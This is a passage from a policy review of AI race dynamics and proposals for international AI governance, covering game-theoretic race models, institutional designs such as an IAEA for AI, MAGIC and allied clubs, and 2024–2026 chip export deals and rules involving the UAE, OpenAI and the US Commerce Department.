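Roussel and colleagues model states directly and represent rivalry in nearly the same way as the 2013 paper. The state that wins safely gets 1 and the other gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and works much like enmity in the earlier paper. But their states can choose a moratorium, and a state that races has a fixed level of safety, set at 0.85. The model can therefore show why states might stop racing, but not how competition gradually leads those that continue to take fewer precautions.

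*Safety Not Guaranteed* models a state that is behind and must decide whether to use a technology before learning how to make it safe. In this model, the state waits until it catches up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile, or if the lagging state is not very capable. The worrying case is a capable state facing a bitter rival, which may describe the great powers better.

### Later models: how many competitors, and how they behave

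*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. This supports the 2013 result about the number of teams. Beyond a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The paper finds that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances.

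*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how competition can either hasten or delay the release of an AI system. A firm may release too early to gain the advantage of being first, or wait too long because it hopes to learn from a rival's experiment. Premature release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. A seller that gave several states the same AI model would make their technologies very similar.

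*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players that learn about safety at the same fixed rate, but acknowledges that the real race may include companies and smaller states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, the risk a developer imposes on others, and the contest for first place. This distinction is useful to a coalition because sharing the prize would weaken that contest but leave each developer with little reason to consider the harm it might do to outsiders.

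All these models assume that decision-makers calculate well, but experiments suggest that a player's position in the race also matters. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe development, which moves them forward one step at a cost, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps but adds to their risk of a setback. They do not know when the race will end, and the leader at the end takes the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in this kind of race took risks when it gave them a chance to catch up. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices once the analysis accounted for their position and the history of play.

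The analysis was exploratory, and the players were not governments. If governments behave similarly, a coalition will have the most trouble keeping a member that is falling behind, and that state will also be the most willing to pay a seller for a chance to catch up.

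## 2018 to 2024: designs for international AI institutions

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers and AI companies proposed international AI institutions, some with inspectors and penalties. Hardly any of the proposals mention the risk that a seller could make governments bid against one another. That risk is still a useful test of them, because each needs a way to deal with a member, or a company in a member country, that offers an outsider access to advanced AI.

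In 2018, Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar in New Zealand, and Judy Goldsmith, an American computer scientist, proposed an intergovernmental organisation to set standards for AI. They argued that separate national rules for a technology that crosses borders would probably conflict. In a revised version, published in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* in 2020, they accepted that an existing body might do the job instead. One candidate was the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had first planned as an "International Panel". It started in June 2020 with 15 members, including the United States and the European Union but not China.

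The partnership's experts wrote reports and ran projects. The partnership had no binding rules about selling AI, so a member could have let a company sell a powerful model to a hostile government without breaking any. In 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Governments never created the separate regulatory body that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had first proposed.

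### An IAEA for superintelligence

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a blog post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, brought the idea of an international authority to a much wider audience. Less than six years earlier, Brockman had reportedly suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers. The three wrote that within ten years AI might outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest companies. They thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for such systems.

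The authority would oversee every project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how widely they deployed their systems. Projects below the threshold would need no licence. Companies could first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual governments could then impose them. The post also suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project, or everyone could agree to limit how much capabilities grew each year.

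An authority that can limit deployment could presumably forbid a company to sell its system abroad, but the post does not explain what would happen to a country that refused to join, or to a company that moved there. According to the post, stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. The proposed authority would need much of the same surveillance, since a developer in a non-member country could otherwise cross the threshold unnoticed. Its one clear advantage over a ban is that a developer has less reason to hide if it can pass an inspection and continue.

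### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

If an operator diverts plutonium, IAEA inspectors may notice that some is missing, but copying a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, leaves the original intact. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that running an advanced model takes much less computing power than building one, so many firms and states could use a copy. A company could also send a model's weights abroad within hours, whereas South Korea's purchase of a French reprocessing plant moved slowly enough for the United States to stop it.

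The usual reply is that inspectors should monitor how developers build models. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and OpenAI hoped that tracking both would make its proposed authority workable. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could at the time gather enough chips to train a leading model. This is a good reply for models that have not been trained yet, but once a model exists, controlling it depends on how well its developer guards the weights.

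Chips are also harder to regulate than fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Ho and colleagues observe that billions of people already used AI in 2023, whereas most governments can do without a uranium enrichment plant, so an agency would have to decide which AI systems to leave alone. Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling roughly tenfold every two years, according to research Ho and colleagues cite. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and an agency with a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous projects.

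Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time. Trager and colleagues also expect adjustments. They note that regulators could estimate how fast algorithms were improving, without seeing the algorithms themselves, by comparing models' test scores with the computing power used to train them. However, each reduction would bring more ordinary work under inspection, and a large enough reduction would put many companies and universities under an agency meant to oversee only a few.

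A third problem is that the IAEA did not restrain the states that already had nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, its inspectors check the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, whose position in AI is most like that of the nuclear powers under the NPT. Trager and colleagues add that the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, while the great powers' interests in AI diverge more. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the great powers can block action, and this process may be too slow for AI.

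Defenders of an agency can point to other interests that the great powers share. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that these powers all want to avoid a global catastrophe and to keep small groups from having AI that could threaten them. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring could check large training runs without exposing secrets, though they warn that negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for biological weapons. The objection about the great powers is the hardest to answer, because a government can refuse to admit inspectors however good the monitoring tools are.

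UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of an AI agency like the IAEA in June 2023. His advisory body on AI did not recommend one in its September 2024 report. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel with no power to inspect. In 2026, AI companies returned to the idea of a global body.

### Four institutions, and a channel for access

Ho and colleagues, who included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts agree on the technology's risks and opportunities, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps check compliance. An AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to leading models to study how to make the models safe. The Frontier AI Collaborative would obtain advanced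 AI and distribute it to countries that could not build it themselves.

The Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies. It could buy access from leading developers or pay them to build what its members needed. One precedent is Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. Ho and colleagues mainly wanted to help people the market serves badly, and doubted access alone would help much in places without good internet connections, training or local businesses able to use AI.

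Their more speculative suggestion is more relevant to bidding. Governments could receive the Collaborative's technology in return for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral group with strong AI of its own might also make falling behind in a race less disastrous for a state. In the earlier auction example, a seller could collect 90 from three states that each feared a loss of 30. If guaranteed access to a comparable system cut each loss to 10, the seller could collect at most 30. Ho and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it shows why a state with a dependable supplier has less to fear from an auction.

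A member might let an outsider use its access. If the Collaborative runs the model on its own computers, it can close the member's account, although the outsider may already have used the model's answers to train an imitation. The Collaborative cannot take back the weights if the member holds them. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest tight security, along with either excluding states likely to use AI for "non-peaceful" ends or admitting only those that have accepted the wider rules. But the excluded states may be willing to pay the most for access.

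A company could also supply both the Collaborative and an outsider. The Collaborative would be only a customer, so it could not stop the sale to the outsider unless its contract forbade such sales. Otherwise, the company's home government would be responsible for stopping the sale, perhaps under rules set by the Governance Organization. Ho and colleagues suggest that such an organisation could withhold AI technology or computing power from states that refused to take part, and that its members could restrict imports from those states. They leave open how the organisation would punish a powerful member.

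Governments have since built something like the Commission. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors, chaired the first International AI Safety Report, which appeared in January 2025 with support from about 30 countries. The UN's scientific panel has a similar purpose. Several governments have also set up institutes that do a small part of the Safety Project's work by testing AI models. The Collaborative remains a proposal, and governments that want advanced AI mostly negotiate with companies or the US government.

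### Certifying countries and cutting off trade

Trager and colleagues proposed to enforce AI standards mainly through the threat of lost trade. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt agreed minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. In one version, the country's regulator would license large AI models, the firms that trained them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre that rented computing power to an unlicensed developer could lose its own licence.

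Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips and AI models to those countries. Civil aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests that a few major players could start the system and that the trade bans would draw in others.

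In the stronger version, a country would have to write the bans into its own law before it could be certified. International agreements often fail because each government wants to leave the burden of punishing violators to others. Under this version, each member would have to punish violators to keep its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

If a company in member country A wants to sell its model to X, an uncertified country, A's regulator should refuse permission. If X then approaches a company in B, another member, B should refuse too, under a "no undercut" rule that existing export-control groups use to stop buyers from shopping around. The nuclear exporters' guidelines of 1975 asked members only to consult about difficult cases. If A allows the sale anyway, it can lose its certificate, and the other members must bar its AI products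 or risk losing their own certificates.

For a small trading country, that penalty could easily outweigh the price X would pay. It would deter the United States much less, because the other members might need American chips and models more than the United States needed their markets. Trager and colleagues admit that if a key state left, it could set off a cascade of others dropping the bans. A penalty imposed after an audit would also come too late to recover the weights. Customs officers would have trouble telling whether a foreign model had helped to design a car or write software, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

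The plan leaves out AI that a government builds for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues thought civilian rules were more urgent and more feasible, and could serve as a testing ground for military ones. But the rules would not stop a state from selling a military system to an ally or sharing it, and rivals might fear such systems most. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security also recur across the AI rules it surveys. Governments often regulate these areas through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether any rules exist.

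National regulators would inspect the leading companies, so the international staff would learn fewer secrets. This would make the plan easier for the United States to accept but harder for China to trust, because China would depend heavily on American officials to judge American companies. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect on their behalf.

Some evidence supports using trade as a penalty. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties which found that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may attach such penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep, so the penalties may have less effect than the comparison suggests.

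Trager and colleagues hoped a global summit would begin the process and governments would settle the organisation's structure within six months. Britain held an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and others signed a declaration on AI risks there but did not create the organisation.

### MAGIC: one developer for the world

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only organisation in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban everyone else from training models with more than a fixed amount of computing power. They argued that checking a model after a company has built it could be too late, because dangerous abilities might appear during training.

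They suggested a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training. Trager and colleagues mention the same figure, but as the point where a developer would need a licence. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, took about 20 times as many operations, so the ban would have applied to the kind of model already on sale. Narrower systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

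Cloud companies would enforce the limit at first. Most AI developers rent computers from these companies, which already record how much computing each customer uses. Later, members would keep a directory of advanced chips. They would refuse to sell chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs might be less capable, which would make them hard to sell in a competitive market. A monopoly could still use them. But research might be slower, since a single institution would try fewer approaches than many independent laboratories.

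For security, the consortium would keep its most sensitive computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and monitor their private lives. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. In 2014, Bostrom had imagined similar isolation for a joint project.

Every state could join the consortium and share its benefits, but only carefully selected scientists would work on the most advanced systems. The first benefits would probably be scientific results, such as those behind new medicines, because these cost almost nothing to share with another country. If the consortium later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the economic gains. The proposal has no formula for dividing these gains and no rules for how members would vote.

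A company that followed the rules would have no advanced system to offer an outsider, so MAGIC would remove the kind of seller that appears in the countries plan. A company could still train a model secretly or smuggle chips to a non-member, and a scientist could steal the consortium's work. A member could also end the monopoly by passing on the weights of a general-purpose system, though passing on a medicine would do little harm. The planned penalty is to cut off the offender's supply of chips, which would have little effect on a state that made its own or already had enough to run what it had taken.

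Governments might also compete for influence inside the consortium, because it would decide who received the world's only advanced AI. MAGIC would put its work in a single facility, perhaps in Singapore, or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories, whereas the 1946 nuclear plan would have spread its plants across many countries. A single site is easier to guard against theft, but a great power that captured it would gain much more than it would by capturing one site of many.

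In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil combined MAGIC with a worldwide cap on computing power, which they thought would let the consortium do its research without a race. Hausenloy and colleagues did not examine whether governments would agree to such a plan, but they suggested that the United States and a few other countries with most of the leading developers could begin with national bans and turn them into a treaty. They cited the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can give up a dangerous technology. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals, whereas nobody yet had a safe system to replace the models MAGIC would ban.

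No government has adopted MAGIC. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, but lets them continue. MAGIC has had more influence on later treaty proposals, which also combine a limit on training with control of chips.

### The clubs of 2024

In 2024 several writers proposed that an international coalition start with the United States and its allies. Trager and colleagues had considered such clubs in 2023. Allies would share information more readily and agree faster, but states outside the club would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate.

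In July 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, proposed a coalition in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). The title refers to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's offer of nuclear technology in return for safeguards. Coalition members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that might otherwise miss out, and prevent non-members from undercutting these efforts. Their leverage would come from advanced chips, which depend on equipment and factories in a small number of countries, mostly American allies.

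Governments in O'Keefe's club could use export controls to stop their companies from selling chips to outsiders. They could also restrict the rental of computing power, since a foreign developer can use chips in another country without importing them. The supplier countries would have to act together, because otherwise a Dutch or Japanese company could fill an order the United States had refused, as West Germany did when it sold nuclear technology to Brazil.

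Later the same month, Altman called in The Washington Post for a US-led coalition. He framed the choice as whether democracies or authoritarian governments would shape AI. He wanted better security at AI companies, more data centres and clearer rules for exports. He also proposed a fund to help countries build computing capacity if they agreed to follow democratic rules for AI. He now described his earlier idea of an IAEA for AI as one model among several.

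In October Amodei, who had opposed the countries plan at OpenAI, set out an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by building quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use the lead to gain military superiority while offering AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its adversaries might find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

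The clubs would require different kinds of restraint. Members of O'Keefe's club would limit both what their own developers could do and what outsiders could buy. Amodei's entente would require rivals to give up a race that the democracies were trying to win. Altman's fund falls between the two, because recipients would have to follow rules but the United States would build faster.

A club can exchange benefits for restraint only if it can withdraw the benefits. If a country uses a model over the internet, the club can cut off access almost immediately. Cutting off chip supplies takes longer to have an effect, because the country can keep using the chips it has until it needs new ones. If the club hands over a model's weights, it loses its leverage at once. Members would therefore do better to rent out AI than to give it away. But a government that depends on rented AI may fear a sudden cutoff,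 and another supplier could win it over by offering chips or weights with no conditions.

### Does a club against China create the rivalry it fears?

Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that a club might make decisions more easily but find it harder to recruit other countries later. That problem is especially serious for the entente, which openly seeks military superiority over the state it hopes to persuade. If the United States and China are in an assurance game, a declared American plan to win would make China less confident of American restraint and give it a reason to build its own chips and models faster.

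Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the entente a delusion shortly after Amodei's essay appeared. He argued that nobody knew how to control AI far beyond human ability, so whoever won the race would be the first to lose control. He wanted both countries to adopt safety standards out of self-interest and to develop AI for people to use as a tool. His argument would fail if a coalition could work out how to control such a system before finishing it, which is partly why supporters of the entente want a large lead.

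The 2013 race model shows how the two sides might each be partly right. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the level of enmity. Suppose a club doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but its hostility also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety stays at 0.4. The club makes the race safer if enmity rises proportionally less than the lead, and more dangerous if it rises proportionally more, but nobody has good estimates of either change.

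China had already objected to such clubs in October 2023, when its government issued an initiative on AI governance that opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. These moves fit the critics' prediction, but the clubs did not necessarily cause them. China had announced in 2017 that it planned to lead the world in AI, and the United States had restricted chip exports since 2022, so a defender of the entente could equally argue that China would have competed anyway.

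A small club can also be a step towards a larger agreement. Trager and colleagues suggest that if a few states could go ahead alone, the others might negotiate more seriously. For that to work, the club must publish terms that a rival could meet. O'Keefe's framework might offer such terms if membership depended on regulation and sharing. The entente's terms would be harder to meet because they include accepting the coalition's superiority and helping to promote democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party could hardly do without endangering its rule.

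The US government adopted parts of the club proposals, mostly those about supply. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into tiers and gave close allies the easiest access to chips. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply with most of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, urged the administration to keep some form of tiers, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips as leverage. Later that year Washington allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to resume some sales to China, which the entente was supposed to prevent. In December the United States and several partners launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains for chips and AI, but it set no joint limit on how members develop frontier models.

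## 2024 to 2026: bargaining over chips, data centres and access to models

While O'Keefe, Altman and Amodei were describing clubs of allies, companies and governments were already bargaining over chips and data centres. In most of these deals, the United States and China competed for the same customers, or a Gulf state used its money and electricity to get better terms from Washington. None matched the countries plan of 2017, in which a single laboratory would have sold AGI to rival great powers. The deals were for chips and present-day models, but governments might bargain much harder over a system that could decide a war.

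### Altman's chip venture

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Altman wanted to raise up to $7 trillion to make AI chips, 13 times the value of all chips sold worldwide in 2023 (as cited in Fortune, 2024). He was already talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Global Finance's *Altman Ups AI Arms Race* names four state investment funds he courted, one in Saudi Arabia and three in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chaired two of the Abu Dhabi funds. He also chaired and controlled G42, the country's leading AI company and another possible investor.

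A Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished gave a vaguer account, in which Altman hoped to raise billions and had not decided what to build. He had told some investors that he needed Washington's approval to go ahead, and he had met the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The US government had at least two ways to stop him. A committee under the Treasury could review the foreign investment on security grounds, and the Commerce Department could refuse export licences. Since October 2023, companies had needed a licence to send certain advanced chips to Saudi Arabia or the UAE, because American officials feared that Chinese firms would obtain the chips there or rent their computing power.

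The Gulf funds would have invested in return for a share in the world's chip supply. The reports mention no promise of exclusive access and no attempt to make the Gulf governments outbid one another, so the venture resembled the countries plan more in its source of money than in how Altman meant to raise it. They also don't mention anyone loosening or tightening safety conditions. Altman treated his home government's consent as essential, which fits the earlier point that a home government can shut down a company's bidding.

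### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The bargaining had begun the year before. G42 used Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, a telecoms equipment and AI chip maker under US sanctions. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that G42 reached an understanding with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, that it would cut back its presence in China or face possible punishment from Washington. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, increased the pressure by asking the department to consider putting G42 on a trade blacklist, OODA Loop reports.

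G42 denied any connection with the Chinese government or its military industry, but it gave up its Chinese suppliers and began to sell its stakes in Chinese companies. In return it expected reliable access to American technology such as Nvidia's chips. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) quotes what G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times: "We cannot work with both sides." A White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, called Microsoft's investment a "positive development" because it pushed Huawei out.

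American and Chinese suppliers were competing for G42's business. Competition between suppliers had helped Brazil obtain sensitive nuclear technology in the 1970s, but G42 accepted stricter terms, presumably because it wanted American chips more than Chinese ones and because Washington could hurt it, as it could have hurt South Korea in 1976.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an assurance agreement on security and responsible AI, which they wrote in consultation with both governments. Washington later let Microsoft send advanced chips to its own facility in the UAE, with conditions, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*. Overall the deal tightened the conditions on G42, but the main condition was about keeping American technology away from China. A company that drops Huawei can still build a dangerous model, and this distinction between securing technology and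 preventing dangerous models matters in nearly every later deal.

### The Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to replace such case-by-case bargaining with general rules. The AI Diffusion Framework put 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and much of Western Europe, in a top tier that could buy chips without limit. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, were in the bottom tier and could not buy them. All other countries were in a middle tier. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out their allowances in numbers of advanced GPUs (the processors that train and run most AI models).

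| Buyer | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Anyone placing a small order | About 1,700 GPUs, with no licence and no effect on the country's cap |
| All unverified buyers in a middle-tier country | 50,000 GPUs between them |
| The same buyers, if their government signed an agreement with Washington | 100,000 GPUs |
| A company with headquarters in a middle-tier country that met US security standards | 320,000 GPUs over two years |
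| A company from a close ally that met those standards | Up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing capacity, placed in countries around the world |

The framework would also have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exclusions for some allies, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Developers could still publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The licence requirement bore on the bidding objection because an American laboratory would have needed permission to give its best closed model to most foreign governments.

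A middle-tier government could know in advance that signing an agreement would raise its cap by 50,000 GPUs, and that offering more money would not raise it further. To sign, it had to bring its export controls, clean energy and technology security into line with American policy. Governments could therefore bid only with their policies, and only for a fixed reward. The framework's weakness was political, because it placed dozens of friendly countries in the second rank, and some of them might have turned to China.

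### OpenAI's advice to Washington

OpenAI gave its view of the framework on 13 March 2025, in response to the new Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI plan. The submission, signed by its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, proposed keeping the three tiers but admitting far more countries to the top one (Lehane 2025). A country could enter the top tier by committing to "democratic AI principles" if there was little risk that its chips would be diverted. The middle tier would hold only countries that had failed to prevent diversion, and they could earn promotion. China and a few countries aligned with it would get nothing.

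The submission also recommended that the government abolish national caps on computing power and coordinate bans on Huawei's chips among the top-tier countries. It proposed a "Compact for AI" under which US allies and partners would get easier access to capital and supply chains and agree on standards for protecting data centres. Over time the compact would grow into a global network that competed with China's.

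This would be a coalition in the broad sense, with fairly demanding proposed security rules. Top-tier data centres could be required to refuse work for Chinese military and intelligence services, use no Chinese chips and guard model weights closely. The compact would not limit how members developed frontier models. In the United States, OpenAI wanted federal protection from state AI laws and a voluntary federal safety partnership for companies, partly because it argued that China gains when American companies face more rules.

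Lehane made the underlying argument more bluntly in an interview with the Brunswick Review, shortly before Trump's January 2025 announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project in the United States. "This is a zero-sum game," he said. He argued that about $175 billion was waiting to be invested in infrastructure around the world, and that it would go to projects backed by either the United States or China. The March submission put the figure at "hundreds of billions".

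The money is zero-sum only if the total is fixed and each investor has to choose one side. Washington forced G42 to choose, but Gulf funds have increased their AI investments as opportunities appeared. Lehane's argument resembles the sales argument about China that Aschenbrenner attributed to OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI made it openly to its own government in 2025, which is ordinary lobbying. The argument can still intensify a race, because an official who believes that China will supply any data centre the United States doesn't sell has a reason to relax the terms of sale.

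### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration withdrew the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements would have applied. Powers (2026) notes in *Nvidia in the Gulf* that Trump arrived in Riyadh with a group of technology executives the same day, and describes his approach as more transactional than Biden's. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the framework would have burdened companies and damaged relations with the second-tier countries. It promised a replacement and warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

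Within days the UAE had a deal that let it import up to 500,000 AI chips a year, according to people familiar with the deal cited in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Some of the chips would go to a new campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, the largest AI site outside the United States. OpenAI and its partners, including G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, would build a one-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE. They expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*.

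The agreed number was ten times the framework's basic cap for a middle-tier country, and about three times what one verified national company could have bought in a year. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because several companies could have won verified status and American firms could have built in the UAE under their own allowances. Actual exports also lagged behind the agreed number. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

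In return, the UAE had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. By the article's calculation, such terms would double the price of the hardware for buyers elsewhere. That probably overstates the burden, since the investor would own an American asset that may earn a return. A government that pays a seller not to arm its rival, as in the auction model, gets no such asset.

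The UAE was the bidder, offering capital, land and electricity in exchange for chips. The US government was in effect the seller, although the chips belonged to Nvidia and other companies, and it used their products to obtain investment for the United States. The deal greatly loosened the limits on the number of chips but kept some protection against diversion.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI built its OpenAI for Countries programme, launched in May 2025, around the same exchange. Partner governments get help with data centres and AI services, and they commit to invest in expanding Stargate in the United States. In a statement on the programme's security, OpenAI lists three aims: to extend its technological lead, to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, and to build a "broad international coalition to promote U.S.-built democratic AI".

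Governments would help pay for OpenAI's infrastructure and get access to its technology, which Clark also remembered as the purpose of the countries plan. But the programme differs greatly from that plan. OpenAI now consults the US government, including the officials responsible for export controls, and presents the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI, which rules out a sale to Putin. It has not offered any country exclusive access. Its appeal to foreign governments relies less on fear that a neighbour will buy the technology than on a choice between American and Chinese suppliers.

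One condition in the statement goes beyond keeping secrets from China. OpenAI reviews the risks of each new model before deploying it, and accepts that some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations. It also controls who can access its models and systems. These safeguards are useful and let OpenAI withhold a model from a partner that misuses it. But the partners have no say in what OpenAI builds, and OpenAI alone decides what is too risky. It would lose business by deciding against a partner that had paid for a data centre.

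### American export rules in 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered turning the Gulf terms into a general rule. Under a draft that became public in March, orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips would have gone through quickly. Buyers of larger quantities would have needed advance permission and might have had to admit American inspectors. A company that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to give the United States security assurances.

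The department withdrew the draft within weeks. A US official told Reuters that the draft had never gone beyond an early stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. On-site inspection would have been useful to a coalition for verification, but the draft tied it to a payment for the United States, which would have made it harder to present as a rule for everyone's safety.

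The UAE did better by negotiating for itself. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it into Country Group A:5, whose members get the most generous exceptions from licensing. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), officials cited the country's defence partnership with the United States and its promises to protect American technology. Washington still controls the list of buyers, because only named parties may receive advanced chips without a licence, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects reports in some newspapers that the UAE could now buy the chips freely.

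In November the bureau issued a replacement for the Diffusion Framework, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier but never formally repealed. The new rule mainly covers the renting of computing power. A Chinese company that could not import the best chips might use them over the internet in another company's data centre, and the bureau had earlier advised that supplying computing power was not in itself an export. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-owned firms with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulation's measure of chip power. Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites.

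A foreign data centre that already has the chips also needs permission before renting that much computing power to a Chinese firm, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence too, with an exception for certain American-related parties. Shipments to the UAE now also require one unless every party is on the approved list.

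Together, these measures tighten controls on who can use American chips. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removes the framework's control on exporting model weights. That control had never operated in practice, but its formal repeal means that US export rules restrict the rental of chips more closely than the sale of a finished closed model. The bidding objection is more about such sales.

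The rule took effect on 19 November but may still change, and the public can comment on it until January 2027. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, an unusual remark that points to a split within the government. A foreign government that accepts American conditions has to guess which of these agencies will prevail next year.

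### Selling chips to China

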